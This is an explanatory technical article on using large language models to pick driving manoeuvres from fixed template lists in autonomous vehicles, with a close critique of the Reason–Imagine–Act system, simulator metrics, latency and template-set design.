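# Large language models as high-level decision makers for autonomous vehicles: template selection, structured outputs and reliability

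## Where a language model sits in a self-driving system

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, has learned from very large amounts of text to predict which text comes next. Since 2023, research groups have tried these models inside self-driving systems, often to pick the next manoeuvre, such as keeping the lane, slowing down, changing to the left lane or stopping. The model picks from a fixed list of named driving behaviours, called templates (many papers call them meta-actions), and ordinary software does the steering and braking. The part of the system that picks a template is called the decision layer. Most of the evidence on how well this works comes from simulators.

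### One moment on a motorway

Suppose a car is doing 110 km/h. A lorry 60 metres ahead is doing 80, and the lane to the left is free.

Perception software turns camera images and laser-scanner returns into a list of objects with their positions and speeds, which might show one lorry ahead and nothing on the left. Localization software works out where the car is on its map. The *Survey of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) divides the rest of the job into four layers. Route planning picks the roads. The behavioural layer chooses a strategy, such as slowing down behind the lorry or going round it. Motion planning works out a feasible trajectory, which is a path with a speed and a heading at each point. Feedback control then works the wheel and pedals to keep the car close to that path.

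Some current software still has a similar structure. In Autoware, an open-source driving system, behaviour modules decide on lane changes and on stops at stop lines, and motion modules produce a trajectory that usually covers the next 10 seconds in steps of 0.1 second. Autoware's *Planning component design* also describes a separate validation step before control, which checks the trajectory for collisions and can start an emergency response. A language model in the decision layer takes over the behavioural choice, and the layers below it work as before.

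Those lower layers run many times a second. Autoware's *Defining temporal performance metrics on components* reports a tutorial run that produced 10 perception results, 10 trajectories, 33 control commands and 50 position estimates a second. These are observed rates, not requirements. On the real test car in *Lab2Car* (2024), perception ran 20 times a second and planning 10 times a second.

A language model is far slower than that. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Large-Model Reasoning and Real-Time Control via Agentic Fast-Slow Planning*, timed DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model on a remote server, over 48 driving scenes. It took 4.13 seconds per answer on average, and a second model that worked directly from the images took 10.24. DeepSeek-V3 dates from 2024, so newer models may answer faster. In the lorry example, the car starts 60 metres from the lorry and closes at about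 8.3 metres a second, which gives a time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) of 7.2 seconds. After 4.13 seconds, the gap has shrunk to about 26 metres and the time to collision to roughly 3 seconds. At Autoware's rates, the planner has produced some 40 trajectories in that time and the controller more than 130 commands.

The fast layers have to keep driving on the slow model's last instruction until the next one arrives. *ASSCG* (2026) describes a fast planner that stores the slow model's latest guidance and plans with it in the meantime. In one straight-road example, the system consulted the slow model only at frames 0, 22 and 89. This works because an instruction like "change left" stays sensible for a second or two, whereas a steering angle does not. In a closed-loop experiment in *Beyond Planning* (2026), a driving network's score collapsed at 5 perception updates a second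 when the car held each command until the next update. With a fast control path running between updates, the same network scored about as well as before. The network was not a language model, but a system that uses one needs fast lower layers for the same reason.

### How the model writes its answer

The text given to a language model is called the prompt. For a driving decision, it might contain the rules of the task, the list of templates and a description of the scene. The model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it outputs a probability distribution over the next token, as *Large Language Models for Human-like Autonomous Driving* (Li, Katsumata and colleagues, 2024) describes formally. The software around the model picks one token from that distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating until the answer is complete. Each token requires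 another pass, which is one reason a model that writes a paragraph of reasoning before naming a template takes longer than one that writes only the name.

How the software picks depends on a setting called temperature. The model gives each possible token *i* a raw score *z*ᵢ, and the software turns the scores into probabilities with

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

where *T* is the temperature. Say that behind the lorry only three continuations matter, "left" with a score of 2, "slow" with 1 and "keep" with 0. At *T* = 1 the probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. At *T* = 0.5 they sharpen to 87%, 12% and 2%, and at *T* = 2 they flatten to 51%, 31% and 19%. The scene and the scores are identical in all three cases. If the software draws at random at *T* = 1, one answer in three will be something other than "left".

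Developers can set the temperature to zero, which in practice means the model always picks the top-scoring token. This removes the deliberate randomness, but some variation can remain. A server that handles many requests together may add the same numbers in a different order from one call to the next, which can change the rounding in the last digits. If two tokens are almost tied, that small difference can change which one is picked. Because each token depends on the ones before it, an early change can alter the rest of the output.

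A model can also give the same answer every time and still disagree with experts. *CARE Drive* (2026) reports a test in which a vision-language model (one that takes images as well as text) had to decide whether to overtake a cyclist. The prompt included no human reasons for or against overtaking. The model stayed behind the cyclist in all 30 runs at identical settings, but the experts whose judgement served as the benchmark recommended overtaking.

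### Naming a manoeuvre, tuning a controller, drawing the path

Researchers have put language models to work at three different depths in the driving system.

In the shallowest arrangement, the one in the lorry example, a text model reads a structured description of the scene and selects a template. In *Reason–Imagine–Act*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026) give the model the car's speed, the speed limit, the traffic-light state, the vehicles and pedestrians ahead, and whether a lane change is legal. The model outputs one of seven templates in a fixed machine-readable format. In *Open-Ended Instruction Realization with LLM-Enabled Multi-Planner Scheduling in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the model's decision triggers one of five conventional planners, such as one for a left lane change, and a standard controller follows the trajectory the planner returns.

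A language model can also work one step deeper, setting numbers for a controller. Many driving systems use model predictive control, in which the controller repeatedly looks a few seconds ahead and searches for the inputs with the lowest total cost. In Chen and colleagues' controller, the cost is the squared distance from the reference path plus a weight, λ, times the squared control effort. A larger λ gives gentler driving that follows the path less closely. A language model can set such weights to suit the situation, and LanguageMPC did something similar in 2023. Chen and colleagues object that this mixes slow deliberation with fast control. They limit their own model to short sequences of "left", "right" and "keep", but the line between choosing manoeuvres and tuning weights is somewhat blurred, because elsewhere in their system a language model adjusts the path planner's cost weights.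 In one example, it lowered the penalty for delaying a manoeuvre from 1 to 0.5 and then to 0.3, until the path turned where it should.

The vision-language-action model sits deepest in the driving system, taking camera images and producing both text and a driving trajectory. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving*, write it as **a** = *H*(*F*(**x**)), where **x** is the input (images, instructions, the car's own speed and steering), *F* is a vision-language model, and *H* turns that model's internal representation into an action. For the lorry, the result would be a row of coordinates curving into the left lane. Hu and colleagues distinguish end-to-end designs, where one model does all of this, from dual-system designs, where the model only supplies guidance and a separate planner produces the path. If the guidance is a named manoeuvre, a dual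 system is close to the template design, but with camera images as input.

The argument for placing a language model deeper in the driving system rests on two problems that Hu and colleagues describe: hand-built connections between modules tend to break in unusual scenes, and perception errors carry through to later modules. The template design is exposed to both. If perception misses a motorcycle in the left lane, the description will omit it, and the language model cannot recover it by reasoning over the description. In exchange, engineers get an output short enough to log, check and reject. Chen and colleagues consider a trajectory taken straight from a language model brittle and hard to verify.

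### Why anyone tried this

In 2023, the main reason for using language models in self-driving systems was to handle rare situations. In *Applications of Large Scale Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving*, Huang, Chen and Li (2023) described driving as a "long tailed" problem, in which the dangerous cases are scarce and therefore hard to learn from data. A model trained on a large amount of human writing might apply some common sense to a case that no driving dataset contained. It could also take on a new task from instructions and a few examples in the prompt, without retraining. Li and colleagues added that people find it hard to trust driving systems whose decisions they cannot interpret. A language model can output a written reason for its decision, though this may not be the real reason.

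Hallucination, the production of content with no basis in fact, was an early concern. Huang and colleagues called it a big problem, and *LLM4AD* (Cui, Ma and colleagues, 2024) listed it alongside delay, since the models typically needed seconds to process text. A language model that samples its words may also respond differently to the same scene on different tries.

### Two simulators and what they score

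HighwayEnv is the simpler of the two main test beds. The Farama Foundation's documentation gives the default set-up as four lanes, 50 other vehicles and 40 seconds of driving. The decision maker receives positions and speeds instead of images and chooses one template a second, while the simulation advances 15 steps. The aim is to drive fast without crashing. A crash subtracts 1 point, and Farama's current defaults award up to 0.4 points for speed, rising linearly between 20 and 30 metres a second. Cui and colleagues report that in tests of DiLu, an early system, the language model completed no tasks without examples in its prompt, and the median run lasted fewer than five decisions, or under five seconds of driving.

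CARLA is a three-dimensional simulator with towns, junctions, traffic lights, pedestrians and weather. It can supply simulated camera and laser data, but tests of text models do not always use it. Sun and colleagues read the scene directly from the simulator's internal state, which amounts to perfect perception, so their results do not show what happens when perception is wrong.

Both simulators allow closed-loop tests, in which the system's decisions change what happens next. If the model delays its decision behind the lorry, the gap shrinks and the next decision is harder. An open-loop test instead compares the model's decision at a given moment in a recorded drive with what the human driver did, and the recording continues unchanged whatever the model decides. Open-loop tests need few resources and are easy to repeat, but they can't show a small mistake growing into a large one, and they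 penalise safe choices that differ from the human driver's.

Closed-loop driving is usually scored with the three metrics that Sun and colleagues define. Collision rate is the percentage of runs with at least one collision, arrival rate is the percentage of runs in which the car reaches its goal, and route completion is the average percentage of the route that the car covers. A run that arrives should count as 100% complete, so route completion should never be lower than the arrival rate. But Sun and colleagues report 21.88% completion and 22.40% arrivals for one of the systems they compare, so at least one of those scores must follow a looser rule than its definition.

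Collision rate on its own is close to useless because it doesn't account for how far the car drove. A system with a 2% chance of a collision in each kilometre will crash in about 9.6% of runs over a 5 km route. If it stops for good after 500 metres, the figure drops to 1%, even though the driving is no better.

Sun and colleagues saw this problem in a version of their system where the language model chose templates with no further safety check on its choices. The car crashed in only 4 of 1,000 runs (0.40%), but it reached its goal in only 302. In at least 694 runs, it neither crashed nor arrived. According to Sun and colleagues, the software that carries out the decisions tends to act conservatively when it has no risk estimates.

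CARLA's public leaderboard had a similar problem. *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* defines its main metric, the driving score, as route completion multiplied by a penalty factor that starts at 1 and falls with every infraction. Under the old rule the factor fell exponentially, and entrants found they could score higher by ending the run partway than by driving on. Suppose each infraction multiplied the score by 0.6 and a car committed four of them, evenly spaced, over a full route. The car would score 100 × 0.6⁴, or about 13 points, if it finished, but 50 × 0.6², or 18 points, if it stopped halfway after two infractions.

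In March 2025, the CARLA team changed the factor to 1 / (1 + Σ *c*ⱼ*n*ⱼ), where *n*ⱼ counts the infractions of each type and *c*ⱼ is their weight (1.0 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.7 for another vehicle, 0.4 for running a red light). If the four infractions are collisions with vehicles, finishing now earns about 26 points and stopping halfway about 21. As long as infractions come at a steady rate, driving further always raises the score. The leaderboard also penalises a car that is much slower than the traffic around it, and it ends the run if the car takes no action for 180 simulated seconds. Sun and colleagues' scores include no penalty for slowness, so in their results timid driving shows up in the arrival rate and route completion instead.

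## One decision cycle step by step: the Reason–Imagine–Act system

The version that reached its goal in only 302 of 1,000 runs lacked the full system's world model, a learned predictor of how the scene will develop after a given action. Sun and colleagues published the full system in May 2026 under the name Reason–Imagine–Act. In each cycle, the language model picks a template, the world model predicts the next second for several versions of that template, and the system carries out the version that looks safest. The language model is DeepSeek V3.2, which runs on a remote server and received no extra training for driving.

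### The prompt and the answer

The prompt has three parts. The first is the scene description, which includes the direction of the current road and the next one. The second is a recent-decision buffer, which records the last few decisions, how the car carried them out, and what the world model predicted. Sun and colleagues included it to reduce oscillation, such as repeated switching between lanes. The third is a fixed instruction that gives the permitted templates and the required answer format.

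The seven templates are "stop", "speed up", "speed down", "maintain speed", "lane changing left", "lane changing right" and "normal behavior". "Normal behavior" means following the lane while obeying traffic rules, so it overlaps with "maintain speed" on an empty road.

The answer comes back as JSON, a text format made of named fields that ordinary software can read. It contains a decision, a rationale and a set of candidates, which are the versions of the template to compare. For the lorry on the motorway, it might look like this:

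```
{
  "decision": "lane changing left",
  "rationale": "The lorry ahead is slower and the left lane is free.",
  "candidates": ["gentle", "base", "fast"]
}
```

The last field may be redundant. Sun and colleagues write that the model proposes the candidates, but also that each template has a predefined group of versions, so it is unclear whether the model's list changes anything.

These versions, or sub-actions, are fairly close together:

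| Template | Versions | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| speed up | soft, base, hard | speed increments of 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 (no unit given) |
| speed down | soft, base, hard | speed decrements of 0.8, 1.5 and 2.5 (no unit given) |
| maintain speed | minus, base, plus | −1, 0 or +1 km/h around the recent speed |
| lane changing left or right | gentle, base, fast | −3, 0 or +3 km/h during the change |
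| stop | soft, base, hard | braking intensity; the soft version keeps the brake below 0.4 |
| normal behavior | maintain, decelerate, hard decelerate, stop | how strongly the car slows |

### Predicting the next second

The world model takes numbers rather than images as input. These describe the car itself (position, speed, heading, offset from the lane centre), the road (lane layout, speed limit, distance to the stop line) and the positions and speeds of nearby road users. The model gives more weight to the road users that matter most at that moment, so a car cutting in fast can receive more weight than a nearer one that poses no threat.

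From this state, *s*ₜ, the world model predicts how much the scene will change and adds the change to what it already has:

*ŝ*ₜ₊₁ = *s*ₜ + *g*(*h*ₜ, *z*ₜ, *a*ₜ)

Here *a*ₜ is the action under test, *h*ₜ is a running memory of recent motion, and *z*ₜ is a random component that represents what the model can't predict. Repeating the step produces a rollout, a prediction of one second of driving. Because the action is one of the inputs, a gentle and a fast lane change from the same starting point produce different rollouts.

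Sun and colleagues trained the world model on drives in CARLA. Traffic Manager, the simulator's built-in driving software, drove the car while random disturbances pushed it towards trouble, and Sun and colleagues made sure to keep the moments just before collisions and lane departures in the data. Apart from a standard regularisation term, the training loss is

*L* = (1/*H*) Σₖ γᵏ ‖*ŝ*ₜ₊ₖ − *s*ₜ₊ₖ‖²

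with the sum running over the *H* steps of the rollout. The factor γ is at most 1, so errors late in the rollout can count for less.

On drives that Sun and colleagues held out from training, the predicted position was off by 0.34 metres on average over the one-second prediction and by 0.85 metres at the end. Speed errors were typically 0.3 to 0.6 metres per second.

### The cost of each version

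To compare the versions, the system takes two numbers from each rollout: *d*, the smallest predicted distance to any other road user, and *l*, the largest sideways offset, both in metres. It adds up three terms for each version and picks the one with the lowest total.

- The critical term is 100 if *d* is below 3.0, and otherwise 0.
- The distance term is max(0, 8.0 − *d*)².
- The lane term is 2.0 × max(0, *l* − 2.8) for a lane change and 8.0 × max(0, *l* − 1.5) for any other template.

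Suppose the model has chosen "lane changing left" while another car is coming up in that lane. With invented predictions, the costs could be:

| Version | *d* | *l* | Critical | Distance | Lane | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gentle | 2.8 m | 3.0 m | 100 | 27.04 | 0.40 | 127.44 |
| base | 5.0 m | 3.4 m | 0 | 9.00 | 1.20 | 10.20 |
| fast | 6.5 m | 2.6 m | 0 | 2.25 | 0 | 2.25 |

The system would take the fast version.

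Real predictions would lie much closer together than these. Neighbouring lane-change versions differ by 3 km/h, or 0.83 metres a second, so after one second the cars in two neighbouring rollouts can be at most about 0.83 metres apart, slightly less than the world model's error of 0.85 metres at that point. For "maintain speed" the steps are 1 km/h, or 0.28 metres a second, which is less than the typical speed error. Sun and colleagues argue that the ranking stays stable anyway, which is possible if the errors shift all the versions the same way. They report errors in position, heading and speed, but not how often the version ranked safest was in fact the safest.

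One second is also a short time for judging an overtaking decision. With the lorry 60 metres ahead and a closing speed of 8.3 metres a second, the gap after one second is still about 52 metres, so the lorry adds nothing to the distance cost of any version of any template. It starts to add to the cost only when it is about 16 metres away, roughly two seconds from impact. The check can therefore catch a dangerously small gap at the last moment, but the language model alone decides whether to overtake.

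The cost also has no terms for red lights, stop signs or progress toward the destination, although the world model's state contains the information needed to compute them.

### A wrong template stays wrong

The world model compares versions of the template the language model has already chosen. Suppose the language model overlooks a motorcycle in the left lane and picks "lane changing left". The three versions would pass the motorcycle at 3.1, 3.3 and 3.6 metres, and their penalties, leaving out the lane term, would be 24.01, 22.09 and 19.36. The system takes the third version, even if staying in lane would have had no penalty, because it never ran a rollout for staying in lane.

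Two hard rules can overrule the template. If a collision with something in front is imminent, the system brakes without running the rollouts. If every version breaks the critical limits, an override replaces the best-scoring one. If the distance limit is the same 3 metres as in the critical term, neither rule would apply to the motorcycle.

When a rollout fails, the system falls back on the middle version if there is one. If a template has no predefined versions, the system carries it out as it stands.

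The language model can correct itself in the next cycle, because the buffer then includes a short message about what the world model predicted. In Sun and colleagues' example, the message reports that a side collision was predicted during a lane change and a mild brake was chosen instead. This doesn't quite fit the mechanism they describe, because a mild brake isn't one of the lane-change versions, and the only override they give as an example is immediate or emergency braking.

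### Handing over to Traffic Manager

The chosen version then goes to Traffic Manager, which the simulator normally uses to drive the background traffic. According to CARLA's *Traffic Manager*, the software builds a short path from points on the map, checks whether it overlaps with other vehicles' paths, checks traffic lights and stop signs, and works out the throttle, brake and steering. Reason–Imagine–Act only changes its settings, such as the target speed or a requested lane change. Traffic Manager, rather than the language model, therefore does much of the ordinary driving, including stopping at red lights.

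Traffic Manager also receives four risk hints, which the system turns into a score:

| Hint | Points |
|---|---|
| gap to the vehicle in front | 3 below 3 m, 2 below 6 m, 1 below 10 m |
| time to collision in front | 3 below 1.5 s, 2 below 2.5 s, 1 below 4.0 s |
| distance to a static obstacle | 2 below 4 m, 1 below 8 m |
| normalised lane offset | 2 above 1.3, 1 above 1.1 |

A total below 3 leaves the car in its low-risk mode, with a following distance of 1.8 metres. A total of 3 or 4 raises the distance to 3 metres, cuts speed by at least 15% and restricts lane changes. A total of 5 or more raises the distance to 5 metres, cuts speed by at least 30% and bars Traffic Manager from making random lane changes.

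If the car in front is 9 metres away with a time to collision of 2.2 seconds, the score is 1 + 2 = 3, and the car slows moderately. At 5 metres and 1.4 seconds, the score is 2 + 3 = 5, which puts the car in the high-risk mode.

In slow traffic, the thresholds could in theory make a car switch back and forth between low and medium risk. A car that follows at 1.8 metres, as the low-risk mode allows, gets 3 points for the gap alone and moves to medium risk. That mode requires 3 metres, but a gap of exactly 3 metres earns only 2 points, which puts the car back in low risk. Sun and colleagues don't report whether this happened.

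### The 2024 driver agent it builds on

Much of this design comes from an earlier agent that Sun and colleagues call MADA. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built it in *Driving Style Alignment for LLM-powered Driver Agent* to make a language model drive like a cautious or risky driver. The agent used GPT-4 to read a description of the traffic and a fixed-size short-term memory, reason step by step, and select from a set of basic driving operations. It then stored the situation, reasoning and action as a new memory and dropped the oldest one.

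The examples of human driving came from 24 people who each drove a 5.7 km urban route. Right afterwards, they watched recordings of the drive and explained every acceleration, turn and lane change in interviews that usually took an hour and a half to two hours. Yang and colleagues used a questionnaire and data from the car to pick out three clearly risky drivers and two clearly cautious ones. The risky drivers averaged 7.4 to 7.7 metres per second, and the cautious ones averaged 5.2 to 5.3.

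Their explanations served as examples in the driver agent's prompt. A second language model, the Coach Agent, also read them, judged the driver agent's recent decisions "Good" or "Bad", and wrote a new guideline after each bad one.

Yang and colleagues tested eight combinations of driving style and method in CARLA, in traffic they had made more prone to sudden manoeuvres. With both the examples and the coach, the cautious agent had 0.73 collisions per kilometre and the risky one 4.78, while agents without a style had 1.53 to 2.12. This is the order one would hope for, but each combination drove only about 1.5 km on average. A single collision in 1,372 metres would give the cautious agent's rate, so one more crash could have changed the results considerably.

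Licensed drivers also noticed the difference when Yang and colleagues showed them a clip of about 30 seconds from each combination. Among the clips of cautious agents, they ranked the one with examples and coach as the least risky. They also tended to score the riskier clips as less intelligent but slightly more human-like (correlations of −0.59 and 0.17).

GPT-4 took several seconds to answer, so Yang and colleagues slowed the simulator down. The tests took about 50 hours to produce eight drives averaging 6.7 minutes, or nearly an hour of computing per minute of driving.

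Research on driving style has since moved towards models that use camera images. *PersonaDrive* (2026), for example, builds on a camera-based driving model and gives it human demonstrations to imitate. Sun and colleagues instead kept the short memory and the choice from a fixed list, and added the world model to check the result.

### Four systems, 1,000 trips each

Sun and colleagues compared the full system with MADA, Traffic Manager alone, and a version of the system without the world model. Each trip had a random start and goal in one of several CARLA towns, with 30 other vehicles and 8 pedestrians.

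| System | Route completion | Arrival | Trips with a collision | Hard brakes per route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 80.05% | 51.10% | 0.20% | 24.58 |
| Without world model | 61.21% | 30.20% | 0.40% | 207.41 |
| Traffic Manager alone | 46.47% | 13.40% | 16.00% | 33.80 |
| MADA | 21.88% | 22.40% | 53.00% | 289.40 |

The full system performs best in every column. It reached its destination in 209 more trips out of 1,000 than the version without a world model. If the trips are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for that gain is about 17 to 25 percentage points, so chance is not a plausible explanation. Hard braking fell by almost 90%.

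Sun and colleagues report that the world model reduces the collision rate from 0.40% to 0.20%, but this is a drop from four trips with collisions to two, which is weak evidence that it improves safety. The exact 95% confidence intervals, 0.11% to 1.02% and 0.02% to 0.72%, mostly overlap. If the two versions were equally safe, six collisions would split at least as unevenly as four to two about 69% of the time. The full system also drove farther, so the version without the world model had about 2.6 times as many collisions per unit of route, but six collisions are too few to establish that difference either.

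One safety measure, stop-sign violations, worsened from 0.01 per route without the world model to 0.09 with it, and the extra distance explains only a small part of this. Sun and colleagues note that 0.09 is lower than the figures for Traffic Manager and MADA, but they don't discuss the increase. The cost function has no term for stop signs, so the world model's ranking doesn't protect against these violations.

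### Half the trips never arrive

Even the full system failed to reach its goal in 489 of 1,000 trips, and collisions caused at most two of these failures. If every arrival counts as 100% of the route, the failed trips covered about 59% of their routes on average. Sun and colleagues don't break the failures down by cause, so readers can't tell whether the cars got stuck, ran out of time or took a wrong turn.

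One possible reason is that the design's cost function rewards distance from other road users and never rewards progress. When the car is close behind another vehicle under "normal behavior", the versions with stronger braking will usually keep a larger gap and so have a lower cost. The risk modes then slow the car further. That would produce few collisions and a lot of waiting, but this is a guess without a record of the failed trips.

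### What caused the improvement

Sun and colleagues' comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the world model's check, which they call the main source of the gain. When they removed the world model, Traffic Manager also lost the four risk hints that set its speed and following distance, and without them it tends to drive conservatively. Part of the gain in arrivals may therefore come from better Traffic Manager settings rather than from choosing between rollouts. Similar hints could probably come straight from the simulator's current state, and a version with those hints but no rollouts would have separated the two effects.

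The experiment also doesn't test a version that keeps the world model but drops the language model, such as one that uses "normal behavior" in every cycle with the same rollouts, hard rules and risk modes. It therefore can't show how much the language model contributed. Comparing the system with Traffic Manager alone doesn't isolate that contribution, because Traffic Manager lacks all the other additions as well.

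The baseline may not have been heading for the goal. CARLA's *Traffic Manager* states that vehicles under its control are "not goal-oriented" and choose a path at random when they approach a junction. CARLA's *Traffic manager* tutorial covers how to give such vehicles a set path, but Sun and colleagues don't say whether their baseline had one. If it didn't, its arrival rate of 13.4% partly measures how often random turns led to the right place, though its collision rate would still be informative.

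The MADA figures have a different problem, which is that MADA's route completion is lower than its arrival rate. The test might count a car as having arrived when it is close to the goal, but that could explain only a small discrepancy. The 776 unsuccessful trips presumably covered some distance too. If they averaged just 10% of the route, the successful trips would have averaged only about 63%, which seems too low for cars that arrived. Perhaps some cars reached the goal by a shorter way than the planned route. Or the test may have confused two destinations, since Yang and colleagues' original agent received a new random destination whenever it reached the last one. Sun and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy.

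MADA was also an odd choice for a strong baseline, because Yang and colleagues built it to reproduce driving styles, including a risky one. Sun and colleagues don't say which style they ran, and a 53% collision rate would mean something different for a risky driver than for a cautious one. They also call the baselines "training-free". The language model in their own system needed no training either, but the system includes a world model trained on CARLA data.

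All four systems read the true state of the scene from the simulator. The world model was also tested on driving much like its training data, because Traffic Manager drove the background cars in the test and the main car during data collection. Human drivers would be harder to predict, and the 0.85-metre error is probably a best case.

### The buffer, bad answers and delay

Sun and colleagues say the buffer reduces oscillation, but their four systems don't include the full one without the buffer, and they don't count how often the car switched between templates. The reduction in hard braking doesn't show that the buffer reduces oscillation, because the version without a world model kept its memory of past decisions and still braked hard 207 times per route.

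The Reason–Imagine–Act paper also doesn't report how often the language model returned broken JSON or a template that wasn't on the list. The fallback for a failed rollout doesn't cover these errors, because rollouts start only after the system has a usable template.

The largest gap in the tests is their treatment of delay. They used CARLA's synchronous mode, and CARLA's *Foundations* explains that in this mode the user's program tells the simulator when to advance. The simulated traffic stands still while the language model writes its answer, so an answer that takes five seconds does not affect the drive. Sun and colleagues give no response times.

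The Reason–Imagine–Act algorithm queries the language model for a template before it checks for an imminent front collision. This order makes no difference in a paused simulation, but on a road, a car doing 50 km/h would travel about 57 metres in the 4.13 seconds that Chen and colleagues measured for an earlier DeepSeek model. The emergency check would then use a scene description from before the wait. Moving the check ahead of the query and running it continuously would avoid this.

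## Choosing the set of templates

The car in Reason–Imagine–Act can perform only the manoeuvres in its list of seven templates. The designer of such a list must decide whether the model's answer names a manoeuvre, a driving mode or a number, whether it combines several choices, and how many seconds of driving it covers.

The simplest design is a single short list of actions. HighwayEnv's standard list has five: change lanes to the left, change lanes to the right, speed up, slow down, or carry on ("idle"). Baimbetova, Yonekura and colleagues (2026), in *Pedestrian-Aware LLM-Driven Behavioral Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*, use almost the same five on a simulated city road with people crossing. Their "stay idle" means keeping the current speed, which could mislead a language model because an idling car is normally standing still.

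A short list of templates is easy to parse and test, but each answer can specify only one action. *DriveMLM* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) instead splits each answer into a path choice and a speed choice. It takes the options from Apollo, an open-source driving system, so that existing motion planners can carry out the answers without major changes.

Other designs use driving modes, controller settings or timelines instead of a plain list of manoeuvres. *LLM-Driven Scenario-Aware Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests LAP, in which the model picks a driving mode and leaves the overtaking itself to the planner, on a simulated racing circuit. In *Fine Tuning a Large Language Model for Tactical Decision Making* (Zhao and Wang, 2025), the model sets the numbers that a truck's cruise control needs and can add a lane change. In *Counterfactual VLA* (Peng, Ding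 and colleagues, 2025), a vision-language-action model writes a timeline of how speed, direction and lane should change over the next 6.4 seconds, then produces the trajectory.

| System | What the model chooses | Possible answers | What turns it into motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighwayEnv | change left, change right, faster, slower, idle | 5 | the simulator's speed and steering controllers |
| DriveMLM (2023) | speed: keep, accelerate, decelerate, stop; path: follow lane, change left or right, borrow left or right lane | 4 × 5 = 20 | a conventional motion planner |
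| Truck study (2025) | cruise speed, time gap, lane change (none, left, right) | two numbers and 3 options | a car-following formula and the simulator's lane-change model |
| Counterfactual VLA (2025) | speed: accelerate, decelerate, keep, wait, reverse; direction: straight, left turn, right turn; lane: keep, change left, change right | 5 × 3 × 3 = 45 at any moment | the same model, which goes on to write the trajectory |
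| LAP (January 2026) | mode: fast or shape-aware; speed: accelerate, keep, decelerate | 2 × 3 = 6 | two planners based on optimisation |
| Pedestrian-aware planner (May 2026) | stay idle, turn left, turn right, accelerate, decelerate | 5 | a text parser and a simple motion model |

### One obstacle, two lists

Suppose a box has fallen onto a road with one lane in each direction. A car is 40 metres away, approaching the box at 10 metres a second, and there is no oncoming traffic. A sensible driver would slow down, move out, pass the box and move back in.

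With the pedestrian-aware planner's five actions, the model's first answer can be "decelerate" or "turn left", but not both. Suppose the model slows the car for a second and then moves it left. Once the car is beside the box, the model receives a new scene description with the car in the left lane and a clear road ahead. "Stay idle" is a reasonable answer to that description, but it keeps the car on the wrong side of the road. The earlier "turn left" didn't indicate that the move was temporary, so the designer would have to put that into the prompt some other way.

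DriveMLM's model can answer "borrow left lane, decelerate" in a single response. Its prompt defines borrowing as temporary use of the adjacent lane, commonly for overtaking or avoiding obstacles, so a planner that follows the definition must return the car to its original lane. Wang and colleagues show a scene in CARLA where Interfuser, a learned driving system, hit obstacles, Apollo stopped in front of them, and DriveMLM borrowed a lane to go around them.

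The decision layer has to pick the right template as well as have it available. The lane-borrowing templates came from Apollo, but on recorded drives Apollo scored only 0.04 for borrowing, while DriveMLM scored 0.89. These are F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms and run from 0 to 1. DriveMLM had an advantage because eight of the 30 scenario types in its training data involve borrowing a lane.

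The closed-loop results are consistent with this. In CARLA, DriveMLM had a higher driving score than Apollo (76.1 against 71.4) because it covered more of the route (98.1% against 92.2%). Its penalty factor for infractions was slightly worse (0.78 against 0.80).

### When the right manoeuvre is missing

An emergency vehicle approaching from behind is a harder test of a template list. In an example from Wang and colleagues, DriveMLM lets a fire engine through by changing lanes, which works because there is another lane. Apollo and Interfuser stay where they are.

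DriveMLM has no good option for letting an ambulance pass on a road with one lane each way and a hard shoulder. "Stop" leaves the car in the ambulance's way, and the options to change or borrow lanes refer to an adjacent lane, not a shoulder. The truck study has a further problem, because leaving the road ends a run as a failure, so its model would have failed the run by pulling over for an ambulance.

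*DriveMA* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a vision-language-action model that outputs one template for the next five seconds, then a trajectory. Its larger set of templates combines four speed options with ten path options. One path option, "shift slightly right", is defined in the labelling rules as ending between 0.75 and 1.5 metres to the right while heading in nearly the same direction. Together with "decelerate", this could make room for an ambulance on a wide road, though 1.5 metres is less than the width of a typical car.

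Accuracy scores on recorded drives don't reveal such gaps, because software first assigns each recording one of the available labels. The labelling rules can also have gaps. In the main rules that Zheng and colleagues publish, a path counts as nearly straight if it stays within 1.5 metres sideways, and as left- or right-oriented if the heading changes by more than 15 degrees. An ordinary motorway lane change moves the car more than 3 metres sideways and ends with almost the same heading, so it fits neither group. The full software presumably handles this case.

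None of the sets in the table has a "none of these" option. If no template suits the scene, the model still has to choose one, and that choice will look the same in the log as a confident one. LAP avoids part of this problem by choosing a mode, which lets the planner use any path it can find, but neither mode is for getting out of the way.

### Options that the road doesn't offer

A list can also include manoeuvres that are unsafe in the current situation. In the truck study, an 8-billion-parameter model not yet trained on driving was travelling at 24 metres a second in lane 0, the rightmost of three, with no vehicle ahead in its lane. It chose to change right, "to maintain safety and efficiency", and drove off the road. Before training, this model completed only 2% of runs with up to three surrounding vehicles.

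One line of code could have prevented that failure by removing "right" from the options whenever the truck is in lane 0. Zhao and Wang instead offer "none/left/right" in every prompt and rely on training to teach the model where the road ends. Fine-tuning raised the model's success rate to 66% in light traffic but lowered it from 48% to 42% with up to seven surrounding vehicles, although Zhao and Wang write that it improved the success rate of all their models. Their two other models reached 100% in both conditions.

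DriveMLM's prompt also always lists every option, along with traffic rules such as stopping at red lights. When a user told the system to drive through a red light, it did. Software could have prevented this by removing every speed option except "stop" at the red light and rejecting any answer outside the shortened list.

DriveMA's labelling process shows how a system might narrow the set of templates before a model chooses one. For a path that bends left, geometric rules first reduce the options to a few candidates, such as a left turn, a left lane change or following a curved lane. A vision model then uses the camera images to choose one. Because the labelling is done after the drive, the path is already known, whereas a car on the road would have to build its shortlist from the map and its sensors.

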